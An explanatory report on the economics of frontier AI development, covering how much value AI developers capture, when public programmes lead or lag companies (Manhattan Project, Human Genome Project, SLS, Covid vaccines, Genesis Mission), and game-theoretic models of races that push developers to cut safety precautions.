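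If the cost of the project fell by a fifth each year, the company would wait five years before starting, and society would go without the benefits in the meantime. Governments often respond to such delays with research tax credits or stronger patents. These bring forward dangerous projects as well as harmless ones, because the company's calculation includes neither D nor any proxy for it.

Making the company pay for all the harm would not fully align its interests with society's either, because a company that keeps only a fraction of the benefits would then be too cautious. Suppose it keeps 10 percent of the benefits and the expected harm is $50 million. Society would gain $140 million from the project, but a company that had to pay for all the harm would expect to lose $40 million and would stay out.

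### What AI developers keep so far

The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen fast. Stanford HAI's 2025 *AI Index* tracked the price of models that scored as well as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, on a test of general knowledge. In November 2022 such a model cost $20 per million tokens, the chunks of text in which AI companies measure use. By October 2024 the cheapest one cost 7 cents, a more than 280-fold drop. By then, a company still charging $20 for the 2022 model would have had almost no customers.

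A developer can keep its prices up only by continually releasing better models. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cites research showing that the prices customers pay have held fairly steady while models have improved dramatically. Customers have received much of the improvement without paying more for it.

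Part of the pressure comes from *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. CNAS reports that an open-weight model usually reaches performance comparable to a leading closed model's within a few months of the closed model's release. Epoch AI estimated the average lag at about three months in October 2025. The lag may be longer in practical work, since a model can match another on published tests and still be less reliable for customers. But open-weight models don't need to be quite as good to hold prices down. CNAS cites an analysis estimating that they have about 30 percent of the market, at prices roughly 90 percent below those of equivalent closed models.

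Some of these competitors may be copying the leaders directly. In *distillation*, a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one, which avoids much of the cost of working out how to produce them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all report that Chinese companies have done this to their models, in breach of the terms of service. In April 2026 the White House announced an initiative against the practice. If it succeeds, the leading developers will keep more of the value of their research.

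Meanwhile, the owners of complementary assets have done very well. CNAS reports that the chip designer Nvidia had revenue of $130 billion in its 2025 financial year and kept 56 percent of it as net profit. Its revenue has since reached $96 billion in a single quarter (Fortune, August 2026, *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates*). Nvidia's profits are partly due to a shortage of factories, most of them in Taiwan, that can make the most advanced chips. AI developers are trying to weaken Nvidia's position. Anthropic, for example, trains its models on chips from Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia's.

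The developers have mostly lost money. The Information reported in September 2025 that OpenAI expected to burn through about $115 billion by the end of 2029. In May 2026, CNAS cited forecasts from investor documents that Anthropic would become profitable in 2028 and OpenAI in 2030. Anthropic's adjusted profit in the third quarter of 2026 suggests that such forecasts go out of date quickly.

A developer that is losing money could still keep much of the value later, because a growing company may choose to spend everything it earns on the next model. But AI developers may have to keep spending this way. If a model loses its advantage within months, the profit from selling it has to cover its training costs before the next one replaces it.

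Whether this continues depends on how the market develops. CNAS considers several possibilities without assigning probabilities to them.

| Market for AI models | What the developer could keep | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| One company far ahead | A very large share | Easier to control who has access, but society depends on one company that is hard to regulate |
| A few leaders, with high costs keeping others out | A moderate share, depending on how hard they compete | A small group can agree on safety practices, or can cut corners to beat one another |
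| Cheap followers catch up quickly | Little | Many organisations have powerful models, and few want to pay for safeguards that rivals omit |
| Most customers choose "good enough" models | Good profits only from the smaller market for the best models | Less money for pushing the frontier, but wide use of cheaper models, many of them open-weight |

CNAS regards a market with a few leaders as perhaps the most likely. Today's market is roughly like this, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ahead and others close behind. In the market with cheap followers, the leaders might stop paying for new models because competitors could copy them for much less. Progress at the frontier would then slow, as in the model above when k is low, but existing abilities would spread more widely.

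### How companies try to keep more

Secrecy is the most direct way to stop others copying. Google published the transformer, but when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and training methods, citing both competition and safety. Celera, which sequenced the human genome in competition with a public project, also restricted access to its data. Keeping a powerful AI method secret slows careless rivals as well as careful ones. But it prevents outside researchers from finding flaws, and competitors may repeat a dangerous mistake they never heard about.

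A developer can go further and keep the model inside the company. It might trade on its own account with a model that is good at picking stocks, or develop drugs with one that is good at biology. CNAS notes that this limits the number of people who could misuse the model. But customers and outside testers never see it, and the company may decide that a model it doesn't plan to release needs fewer safeguards. If someone later steals or leaks the model, there would then be less to prevent its misuse.

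Developers can also make it hard for customers to leave. A bank that has built hundreds of procedures around one company's model would find switching slow and expensive, so it will probably stay even if a rival's model is slightly better or cheaper. This lock-in could give a developer the financial security to delay a release for more testing, but customers also cannot easily punish the developer for a dangerous product. If enough essential services depended on one developer, governments would struggle to shut down its models even after a serious accident.

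Many AI companies are moving into applications, which are finished products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. An application can make money even when several companies have similar models, because customers also pay for convenience and for software that fits their work. The effect on safety depends on the customers. CNAS expects businesses to demand more reliability than consumers do, since a company whose AI system disrupts a power grid or a hospital could face lawsuits. People in the industry generally expect businesses to become the largest source of revenue.

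Business customers will not demand every kind of safety, though. A bank wants a model that handles its accounts correctly, but has little reason to pay extra for one that refuses to help a stranger make a pathogen. Businesses also struggle to compare the risks of different models, because developers write their safety documents mainly for technical specialists. Consumers are even less likely to consider harm to other people, and companies that sell advertising have a reason to maximise the time users spend with a product.

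A company that can't extend its lead can try to use it faster. Suppose a new model can command a high price for six months before a rival matches it. A month of extra safety testing then costs about a sixth of the revenue from that lead. If the lead lasted five years, the same month would cost about a sixtieth. Rapid copying therefore increases the share of revenue that a company loses by being cautious, even though it also lowers the total reward for going first.

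### Safety research helps competitors too

Companies can copy AI safety research just as they can copy other knowledge. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems from human judgements. People compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict which output they will prefer, and the main system learns to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. The technique became standard across the industry, including at companies that had paid nothing for it.

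Suppose a new safety method costs $15 million to develop and would lower the expected harm to outsiders by $10 million at each of five developers. Society would gain $35 million after paying for the research. But a developer that had to pay for all the harm its own models caused would save only $10 million, so it would not fund the work alone. If courts made it pay for only a tenth of the harm, it would save $1 million. The five developers could split the cost at $3 million each, but each would still need to pay for at least 30 percent of the harm its models caused to break even.

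Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that AI companies underfund safety research because much of the benefit goes to others and the costs come up front. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has a professional interest in the insurance mandate he recommends, but his argument about research does not depend on that mandate. He adds that an AI accident comparable to the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island would damage the whole industry's reputation. Each company would therefore benefit from its rivals' precautions but prefer that the rivals pay for them. However, a developer has a reason to share a safety method it already has, because an accident at a competitor could hurt its own business.

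The argument is weaker for research that also makes a model more useful. Training on human judgements helped turn rambling language models into assistants that people would pay for, so companies had good commercial reasons to develop the method. They have much less reason to fund research on rare disasters, or on detecting whether a model is deceiving its developers, unless customers or regulators ask for the results.

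Safeguards also cost money to run after the research is done. CNAS cites reports that the safety checks on leading models use 5 to 16 percent of the computing power needed to answer users. A competitor that copies the checks also pays that cost, but one that leaves them out can charge less.

### Could AI be an exception?

Past innovators mostly sold one kind of product and relied on other companies to make use of it. A developer of very general AI might be able to do far more itself. In 2019 Sam Altman said that OpenAI had no idea how it would make money, and that once it had built a sufficiently intelligent system, it would ask that system for a way. That year OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, a limit that mattered only if the profits could be enormous.

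Such a system could weaken each of the forces that usually leave innovators with so little. A company that used its AI to design drugs or run businesses would never have to show the underlying knowledge to a buyer. It might also create its own complementary assets, by designing the chips or writing the applications that other companies now supply. And if its AI could improve its own successors with little human help (*recursive self-improvement*), a small lead might grow until nobody could catch up. CNAS describes this as one way a single company could take the whole market for AI models.

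So far, the evidence for such a lead is limited. AI developers do use their models to build the next ones. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (Reuters, September 2026) reports Anthropic's own measurement of this. But a company pulls ahead only if its AI speeds up research more than its rivals' AI does, and the leading companies still release competing models within weeks or days of one another. A company that did pull ahead would still need chips and electricity, whose suppliers could raise their prices. A government could also tax its profits or force it to share the technology.

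A company could make large profits without creating large benefits. If it used a superior model to trade shares, much of its gain would come from other traders' losses. This business stealing could pay for further AI development while adding little to the economy.

A developer may not need an unusually large share. If AI raised the world's output by $10 trillion a year, the 2.2 percent share Nordhaus estimated would be $220 billion a year, about twice what Anthropic has committed to spend annually on computing through 2030. With benefits that large, a company that keeps very little of the value can still afford to build the technology, even a version whose expected harm to everyone else exceeds its benefits.

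## Why do public programmes fall behind, and when do they lead?

Public programmes usually fall behind once a technology has paying customers, because companies can then raise money and change their plans faster than governments. Public programmes tend to lead when nobody can sell the technology yet, or when a government suspends its usual rules in an emergency. AI already has paying customers, and so far no emergency has led governments to suspend their usual rules for it. Existing public AI programmes rely heavily on companies.

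### Where the delays come from

A company can promise a supplier several years of payments, but the US Congress usually approves research money one year at a time, and often late. One example is the Genesis Mission, a US programme to speed up science with AI. According to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, Congress had still not passed the programme's budget in November 2026, almost two months into the financial year. Both chambers had rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Department of Energy's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft offered about $468 million for work related to the mission. Meanwhile, the department was running on the previous year's funding under a stopgap law that expired on 11 December. Agencies generally cannot start new programmes under such laws. Congress can also cancel a project halfway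 through. In 1993 it ended the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas, after the project had spent about $2 billion and dug more than 20 kilometres of tunnel.

Procurement rules add further delay. A start-up can rent cloud computers in an afternoon, but the Pentagon took more than four years to sign contracts for the same kind of computers. It invited bids for a single large cloud computing contract in July 2018 and chose Microsoft in October 2019. Amazon sued, the Pentagon cancelled the contract in July 2021, and in December 2022 it signed replacement contracts with four companies.

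Governments also struggle to hire. The main US civil service pay scale stops just under $200,000 a year, and AI companies pay leading researchers many times that. Lockwood, who works in the AI infrastructure business, argues in *A critique of the call for public AI* that higher pay would not be enough, because skilled people also want a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best performers. Governments can avoid the pay scale by using contractors. For example, UT-Battelle, a non-profit company, runs Oak Ridge National Laboratory for the Department of Energy, and its employees are not civil servants. But the company must still work within the budget Congress approves.

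A public programme needs political agreement, which affects its design as well as its timetable. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, belongs to the European Union and six countries, among them China, Russia and the United States. Each member wanted its own industry to learn from the project, so they divided the work of making the parts among themselves. They signed their agreement in 2006 and planned to switch the machine on in 2016. They now plan to begin research in 2034.

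AI companies can reinvest their sales revenue, but a public programme usually has none. If the Genesis Mission does well, its director, Darío Gil, will have a better case for asking Congress for more money. He told FedScoop that the programme was "limited by funding at the scale of the impact we ought to be having".

Most of these obstacles exist for good reasons. Competitive bidding makes it harder for officials to favour their friends, and annual votes let elected representatives stop a programme that is going badly. A government that removes these obstacles can move faster but loses some protection against waste and abuse.

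### What governments do better

Governments can pay for work long before it has a market. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which receives public money, began supporting Geoffrey Hinton's neural network research group in 2004, when few companies were interested in the technology. In 2012 Hinton and two students used a neural network to win an image recognition contest by a wide margin, and Google soon bought their start-up.

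Governments can also persuade rival companies to share what they know. During the Second World War, Merck, Squibb and Pfizer exchanged results on how to mass-produce penicillin. The US government encouraged them to do so and assured them that they would not face antitrust charges. In peacetime, each company would have had good reason to keep its methods secret, and they might have repeated one another's failed experiments.

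A government can also guarantee demand. In 1962 the US government bought practically all the integrated circuits that American firms made, mostly for missiles and the Apollo programme, at an average of about $50 each. By 1968 the price had fallen to less than $3 and most of the buyers were private. The companies had done the engineering, but early military orders let them build factories before ordinary customers would pay.

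### Four cases

Governments and companies played different parts in the four cases below. For the genome and the rockets, the table lists the public programme and the company's project separately. The costs cover different things, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of efficiency.

| Project | Dates | Cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942–1945 | About $1.9 billion, or more than $30 billion today | A test explosion and two bombs used in war |
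| Human Genome Project | 1990–2003 (planned for 2005) | $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars | Free sequence of about 92 percent of the genome |
| Celera | 1998–2001 | About $300 million | Draft sequence with restricted access |
| Space Launch System (NASA) | 2010–2022 (planned for 2016) | About $24 billion by its first flight | Very large rocket, thrown away after each flight |
| Falcon Heavy (SpaceX) | 2011–2018 (planned for 2013) | More than $500 million of the company's money | Smaller, partly reusable rocket |
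| Covid-19 mRNA vaccines | January to December 2020 | About $32 billion of US public money by March 2022, mostly for doses | Two authorised vaccines |

#### The Manhattan Project

The US government was slow to start work on an atomic bomb. Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt about such bombs in August 1939, but the committee Roosevelt set up in response at first provided only $6,000 for research. The work sped up only after British scientists reported in 1941 that a bomb was feasible and after the United States entered the war. The Army took charge in 1942 and exploded the first atomic bomb in New Mexico less than three years later.

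That speed depended on a willingness to spend money on possible failures. Nobody knew the best way to make the explosive material, so General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, simultaneously built plants for three methods of enriching uranium and reactors to make plutonium. Construction of one enormous uranium plant began before its designers had found a workable material for the filters it depended on. The project had first claim on scarce supplies, and when it ran short of copper for magnets, it borrowed more than 13,000 tonnes of silver from the Treasury.

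In today's money, the project's total cost was about what Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend on capital projects in a little over two weeks of 2026. But the US economy was much smaller then, and the project took about 0.4 percent of GDP in its most expensive year. The same share today would be roughly $125 billion.

#### The human genome

The Human Genome Project began in October 1990 as a fifteen-year international effort led by the United States. Its laboratories put new sequence data online for anyone to use, usually within a day. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and a maker of sequencing machines announced a company, soon named Celera, that would sequence the genome by 2001, four years before the public project expected to finish.

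The public project divided the genome into large pieces, worked out where each belonged, and then sequenced them. Celera broke the whole genome into small fragments and used computers to reassemble them. It also used the public project's data, but its own data were not available to the public project on the same terms. Public scientists later argued that Celera could not have assembled the genome without their work. The public budget had also paid for years of mapping and better technology. Celera's $300 million therefore does not show that a company could have done the whole job for a ninth of the price.

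Competition from Celera sped up the public genome project. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity, increased its funding within days of Celera's announcement. By the autumn of 1998 the public project had brought its completion date forward to 2003, and it later set a target of spring 2000 for a rough draft. The two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, because faster sequencing machines had just come on the market and both sides bought them.

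Celera charged companies for its data and limited what they could do with it. Some genes were available only from Celera for up to two years, until the public project sequenced them again and released them freely. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), the economist Heidi Williams compared later research on those genes with research on genes that had been public from the start, and also examined what happened when Celera's genes became public. She found that Celera's restrictions reduced later scientific research and the development of diagnostic tests by about 20 to 30 percent, and that the effect persisted after the restrictions ended.

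She compared what happened with a world in which those genes had always been public, so her result does not show that Celera did harm overall. Without Celera, scientists might have waited longer for all the data. The result also may not apply to every kind of legal protection. Bhaven Sampat and Williams found in a 2019 study that patents on human genes had no large effect on later research, perhaps because patents make the invention public, while Celera controlled access by contract.

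#### Two ways to buy a rocket

In 2010 Congress ordered NASA to build the Space Launch System (SLS), a rocket able to send astronauts towards the Moon. The law required the agency to use existing contracts, workers and Space Shuttle technology where practical, which protected jobs in several states and won the programme lasting support. NASA paid its main contractors on a *cost-plus* basis, covering their expenses and adding a fee, so they had little to lose if the work took longer. Congress wanted the rocket ready by the end of 2016, but it first flew in November 2022. NASA's inspector general estimated that each early flight would cost $4.1 billion, with $2.2 billion going to the rocket and most of the rest to the crew capsule and ground systems.

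NASA had meanwhile tried another approach. In 2006 it offered SpaceX fixed payments for reaching agreed milestones towards a cargo service for the International Space Station, with SpaceX covering any overruns. NASA eventually paid about $400 million, and SpaceX developed its Falcon 9 rocket for about $300 million. A 2011 NASA analysis estimated that developing the rocket by the agency's traditional methods would have cost between $1.4 billion and $4 billion, depending on the assumptions. SpaceX could also sell Falcon 9 launches to satellite companies, which gave it a reason to keep the price down and money to develop Falcon Heavy.

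The comparison has limits. SLS can lift about 50 percent more than Falcon Heavy, and it had to be designed to carry people from the beginning. Falcon Heavy was also about five years late. Fixed prices do not guarantee success. Boeing accepted a fixed-price contract to carry astronauts to the space station, lost more than $2 billion on it, and its first crew had to come home on a SpaceX capsule. Companies may also refuse a fixed price for something nobody has built before, because they cannot estimate the cost.

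NASA had planned to launch Europa Clipper, a probe to one of Jupiter's moons, on its own SLS rocket, as Congress required. Once Congress dropped that requirement, NASA bought a launch on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy instead, for $178 million. But SpaceX was never independent of the government. A $1.6 billion NASA cargo contract rescued it in December 2008, when it had almost run out of money.

#### Covid-19 vaccines

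Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and US regulators authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines eleven months later. The previous fastest vaccine, for mumps, had taken about four years to develop. Both companies used messenger RNA, a technology that had received decades of public research money but had never produced an approved medicine.

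Operation Warp Speed, the US programme announced in May 2020, backed six vaccines of three types and paid for factories before anyone knew which vaccines would work. Moderna received almost $1 billion for development. Pfizer refused US development money but signed a contract in July to sell the government 100 million doses for $1.95 billion if regulators approved the vaccine. The German government gave Pfizer's partner, BioNTech, a grant of up to €375 million. The companies designed and tested the vaccines, while governments took much of the financial risk and guaranteed a buyer.

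Lalani and colleagues calculated in *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines* (2023) that the US government had spent $31.9 billion on mRNA vaccines by March 2022. About 92 percent of it bought doses, and only $337 million was spent before the pandemic. A modelling study in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* estimated that Covid-19 vaccines of all kinds prevented almost 20 million deaths in their first year. Even if the true number were a tenth of that, the purchase would have been very good value.

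### When each side led

The Manhattan Project had one customer, one measurable goal and an almost unlimited budget. Governments rarely have all three outside a war. The Human Genome Project shows that a public programme can succeed at an ordinary pace if its supporters agree on the goal and keep paying for it. Without competition from Celera it would probably have finished later, but its data would still have been free.

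SpaceX did best with a product that NASA could describe in advance and that other customers also wanted. The government could then pay for results instead of supervising the work. This approach suits a technology whose main uncertainty is engineering. It works less well when nobody knows what to ask for, or when the buyer cannot tell whether the product is safe. Vaccine regulators could check the companies' claims using an established method, large trials that could show whether vaccinated people fell ill less often.

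Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and they are famous partly because they turned out so well or so badly. A larger sample, with dozens of ordinary programmes, might show a weaker pattern. But the conditions that favoured companies in these cases are largely present in AI. Customers pay for unfinished models, investors supply capital on a scale governments rarely match, and much of the basic science is already public.

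### What governments spend on AI

Stanford HAI estimates that the US government spent about $20.4 billion on AI-related grants and contracts from 2013 to 2024. Private investment in American AI was $285.9 billion in 2025 alone. The government's highest annual spending in that period was $5.9 billion in 2024, about a fiftieth of private investment the following year.

The two totals count different things. The public total leaves out classified contracts and much of the work that government laboratories do with their own staff. The private total mostly measures investment in AI start-ups, so it leaves out the much larger sums that companies like Google and Microsoft spend on their own data centres. A complete comparison might well show a bigger gap.

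Most of the public money also went to purposes other than building powerful models. Grants made up $15.9 billion of the total, and the median grant was $304,000, enough to support a small research team. The National Science Foundation and the Department of Health and Human Services each supplied roughly 40 percent of the grant money in 2024. The Pentagon accounted for almost three-quarters of spending on contracts and similar agreements over the whole period. European governments awarded AI contracts worth about $3.7 billion over the same years, but that figure excludes grants and is partly based on the maximum value of contracts rather than actual payments.

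### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes its central project as a platform that connects supercomputers, laboratory facilities, scientific data and AI systems. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the stated aim is to double scientific productivity within a decade. MeriTalk's *DOE to Unveil First Genesis Mission Awards July 22* (2026) reports that the department's chief of staff, Carl Coe, gave a deadline of five years in a speech. Neither target means much until someone defines how to measure scientific productivity.

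The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists contributions from more than 15 agencies, including research awards, data and the use of facilities. It is unclear how much of the $5 billion is new money. Gil told Zhang that reports that his office was diverting other research funds to the mission were wrong. FedScoop reports that companies have promised a further $2.5 billion in computing time and access to models.

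The Department of Energy received about 5,000 applications for its first round of awards. In July 2026 it chose 278 teams for a round worth $293 million. The largest award was $60 million over three years, to make nuclear facilities cheaper and faster to build. In October, the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) put the first year's total at 297 projects. These projects apply AI to science, and few of them could lead to a new frontier model.

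The platform was at an early stage that summer. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* reports that, after several delays, officials showed a recorded video of it at a conference. Users of the platform can choose among leading AI models without going through procurement, which removes one cause of delay in public programmes. But companies made those models, so the platform makes it easier for public researchers to use the industry's products.

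Companies are also central to the mission's hardware. Its first new supercomputer, Lux, opened to users at Oak Ridge in November 2026. OLCF, the Oak Ridge facility that runs Lux, says the chip designer AMD is paying part of the cost. In return, AMD is one of the paying public and private partners that share half of the machine's time. The other half goes to the mission. Converge Digest's *HPE to Build Discovery Supercomputer and Lux AI Cluster for ORNL* gave early 2026 as the original date, so Lux was at least several months late. It has just over 4,000 AI chips, according to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026). By contrast, xAI said it had installed the first 100,000 chips in Colossus, which are somewhat less powerful than Lux's, in 122 days.

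A much larger public machine is still only a plan. Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, wants a centre with 100,000 AI chips, and in July 2026 it asked companies and universities how they might help. *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reports that the first phase would need at least $6 billion of private finance over 18 months. That is about five times the annual budget that Congress refused to give the department's AI and quantum office. Investors will want a return, so the laboratory will probably have to sell much of the computing time.

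The mission does plan a model of its own, Genesis-Science-1, for scientific computing. Arcee AI (2026), a start-up, announced that it would find the computing power, train the model and release its parameters. The national laboratories will supply scientific material, design tests and judge the results. This division of labour resembles the vaccine programme's, except that Arcee has announced no government promise to buy anything.

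A separate US scheme, the National AI Research Resource, gives academics computing time that agencies and companies contribute. The National Science Foundation started it as a pilot in January 2024. It helps universities study AI, but it was never large enough to train a model that could compete with the leading companies' products.

### Switzerland, Europe and China

Switzerland has gone further than the United States in building a public model. In September 2025 two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a language model that anyone may use. They published its parameters, training data and methods, and trained it to handle more than 1,000 languages. They trained the larger version, which has 70 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 chips of a public supercomputer. It did well against other fully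 open models but was far behind the best commercial ones. Apertus shows that public institutions that already have a large computer and skilled researchers can train a useful model, but not that they could keep up with companies that replace their models every few months.

The European Union has concentrated on computers. Stanford HAI counts 44 state-backed AI supercomputers in Europe and Central Asia in 2025, up from three in 2018, and attributes much of the growth to EuroHPC, a joint programme of the EU and its partner states. Most are modest. EuroHPC and two German ministries are paying for HammerHAI, a system in Stuttgart that its builder, HPE, says costs €55 million. The largest, JUPITER in western Germany, opened in 2025 with about 24,000 AI chips. The European Commission has also proposed several "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each and expects private investors to pay for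 much of the construction.

China had 85 state-backed AI supercomputers by Stanford HAI's count, as many as North America, Europe and Central Asia combined. It has the fastest machine on the Top500 list of supercomputers, LineShine, at a national centre in Shenzhen, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026). But the list ranks machines by their speed at high-precision arithmetic, which matters much less for AI than for scientific simulation. Most AI companies also do not submit their machines to it.

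A public body briefly seemed to lead Chinese AI. In 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed research institute, announced a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. Since then companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have produced the country's best-known models. The Chinese state influences these companies through regulation, finance and access to computing, so it has lost less control in the shift to companies than a Western government would in a similar shift.

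### Will there be a Manhattan Project for AI?

Several American officials have compared their plans to the atomic bomb project. Gibbons (2026) notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that a commission advising Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI in 2024, and that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" the next year. Coe described the Genesis Mission as "on par with" the original, but its funding is far smaller. Even the $1.2 billion that Congress refused to provide was only about 1 percent of what the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would come to today.

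Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that national security would nevertheless force the government to take over the most advanced AI work, probably between 2026 and 2028. He expects AI to become decisive in war. Training an advanced model requires an enormous cluster of chips, but a spy who steals the finished model's parameters gets most of the benefit without that expense. On this view, a company cannot protect such a secret from a foreign intelligence service, and no government would leave a company in charge of it.

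The main objection is that armed forces already depend on many technologies that governments do not own. Tanks and missiles need steel, electricity and computers, and private firms supply most of them. The government keeps only the last few steps secret, such as the design of the weapon. If an AI model is a general input of this kind, the Pentagon can buy access to it and add its own classified data and software. Taking over the industry would be expensive, and the government could protect most of the same things for less money.

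The disagreement depends largely on how much work it takes to turn a commercial model into a military one. If a model needs months of secret adaptation before it can plan a campaign or break into an enemy's networks, governments can guard that adaptation. The comparison with uranium is much stronger if the model can do those things as soon as a company finishes training it, because the model is then already a weapon.

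Suppliers can also refuse to sell. Lockwood doubts that a big technology company would withhold important services from the government over a political disagreement, and asks for an example. Google is a partial one. In 2018, after thousands of its employees protested, it decided not to renew a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Other companies took over the work, so the Pentagon lost little. It would have more reason to worry if only one company had the model it needed.

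A government might not recognise the danger until a model can already do most kinds of research. By then, many companies and countries might have enough chips to copy the model, in which case seizing the leading developer would achieve little. But if the final advance needed a far larger cluster than anyone had built, a government that recognised the danger early could control that advance by controlling the chips.

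A public project that started from nothing would have trouble acquiring AI expertise, the difficulty Lockwood stresses most. He was responding to *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a 2024 report from Vanderbilt University that calls for publicly owned data centres and models. He argues that such proposals treat expertise as something a government can simply buy, and that they focus on useful applications when most of the cost lies in the data centres, the models and the people who keep them running. He prefers the partnerships through which the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation already acquire supercomputers.

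His point about engineering is convincing, and Lux supports it, since the department needed AMD and HPE to build even a fairly small machine. He is less persuasive when he suggests that companies will tackle hunger and disease anyway because these are bad for profits. A company that loses money from a problem may still have no reason to pay for the solution if most of the benefit would go to others.

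A government that wanted to control frontier AI would therefore have good reason to take over existing companies, or direct them closely, instead of building a rival. The US government has already acted this way on a smaller scale by using export controls to shut down Anthropic's Fable 5. A full takeover is less likely without a war or a serious AI accident, but either could change opinion quickly, as the attack on Pearl Harbor did in 1941. Even then, the government could not force the companies' employees to stay. In 1942 many physicists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb, and AI researchers would need a similarly strong reason to accept secrecy and government pay.

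## Why does competition push developers to go too fast?

Governments have so far left frontier AI mostly to companies, so how fast it advances depends largely on competition between them. A company gains a great deal by building the technology before its rivals, but society benefits only from having it sooner, whoever builds it. If the technology is dangerous, the company also ignores much of the harm its haste could do to others. Economists worked out how rivalry distorts the speed of research, starting with patents, long before anyone applied the idea to AI.

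### Patent races

Suppose two drug companies are level in a race for a patent worth $1 billion, and either could spend an extra $200 million to finish a month sooner. If only one spends the money, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 100%, which is worth $500 million. If its rival has already spent the money, matching it raises the company's chance from zero to 50%, which is also worth $500 million. So both companies spend the money and end up level again, and patients get the drug a month earlier. If that month is worth $50 million to patients, the companies have wasted $350 million of the $400 million they spent.

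Glenn Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) and Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz's *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (1980) turned this problem into a general theory. In a simple version, each firm has a constant chance per year of making the discovery, and spending more raises that chance. Let r be the yearly discount rate, a the chance per year that one of the firm's rivals succeeds, and k the share of the technology's value that the winner keeps. From a small increase in its own speed, the firm gains

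k(r + a)/r

times as much as society does. If the winner keeps everything, r is 5 percent and a is 20 percent, the firm gains five times as much as society. Society benefits only because the discovery comes sooner. The firm also benefits because a rival is less likely to get there first, and that part of its gain is business stealing.

Developers have less reason to hurry when they capture little of the value they create, which counters the push from rivalry. In the same example, a winner that kept 20 percent of the value would have the right incentive. One that kept the 2.2 percent Nordhaus estimated would gain about a ninth as much as society and would go too slowly. Rivalry alone therefore doesn't prove that AI developers move too fast. The better reason to think so is that going faster may leave less time and money for safety.

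### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of a race with this danger. In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

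A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If another team wins safely, the payoff is 1 − e. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity", and it measures how much a team minds losing to a safe rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds losing as bad as a disaster. A company that would go bankrupt if a rival won has a high e even if it doesn't dislike the rival.

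The size of μ determines how much taking risks can help a team win. Dropping every precaution adds at most 1 to a team's score. If μ is 10, the teams usually differ in capability by much more than 1, so recklessness rarely changes who wins. If μ is 0.1, the winner is almost always the team that takes the fewest precautions.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth for AI research in 2013, because teams knew what money and people they had but not how hard the problem was. Under this assumption, all n teams choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning.

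Now let one team lower its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning gives it s on average, while losing to an equally careful rival gives it s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the team's expected gain is εse/μ. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now more likely to fail, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

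se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(ne).

If this formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 when there are two teams and 0.25 when there are four, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 75 percent.

Extra rivals make the race more dangerous here because each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own AI unsafe. They don't change how much a shortcut improves a team's chances, which is ε/μ for any number of teams. Lower enmity makes the race much safer. With e = 0.5, teams choose complete safety in a two-team race and a safety level of 0.5 in a four-team race.

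### Does it help to know where rivals stand?

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about one another. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of s = x/(ne − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams and e is the enmity between them. Less capable teams therefore take fewer precautions.

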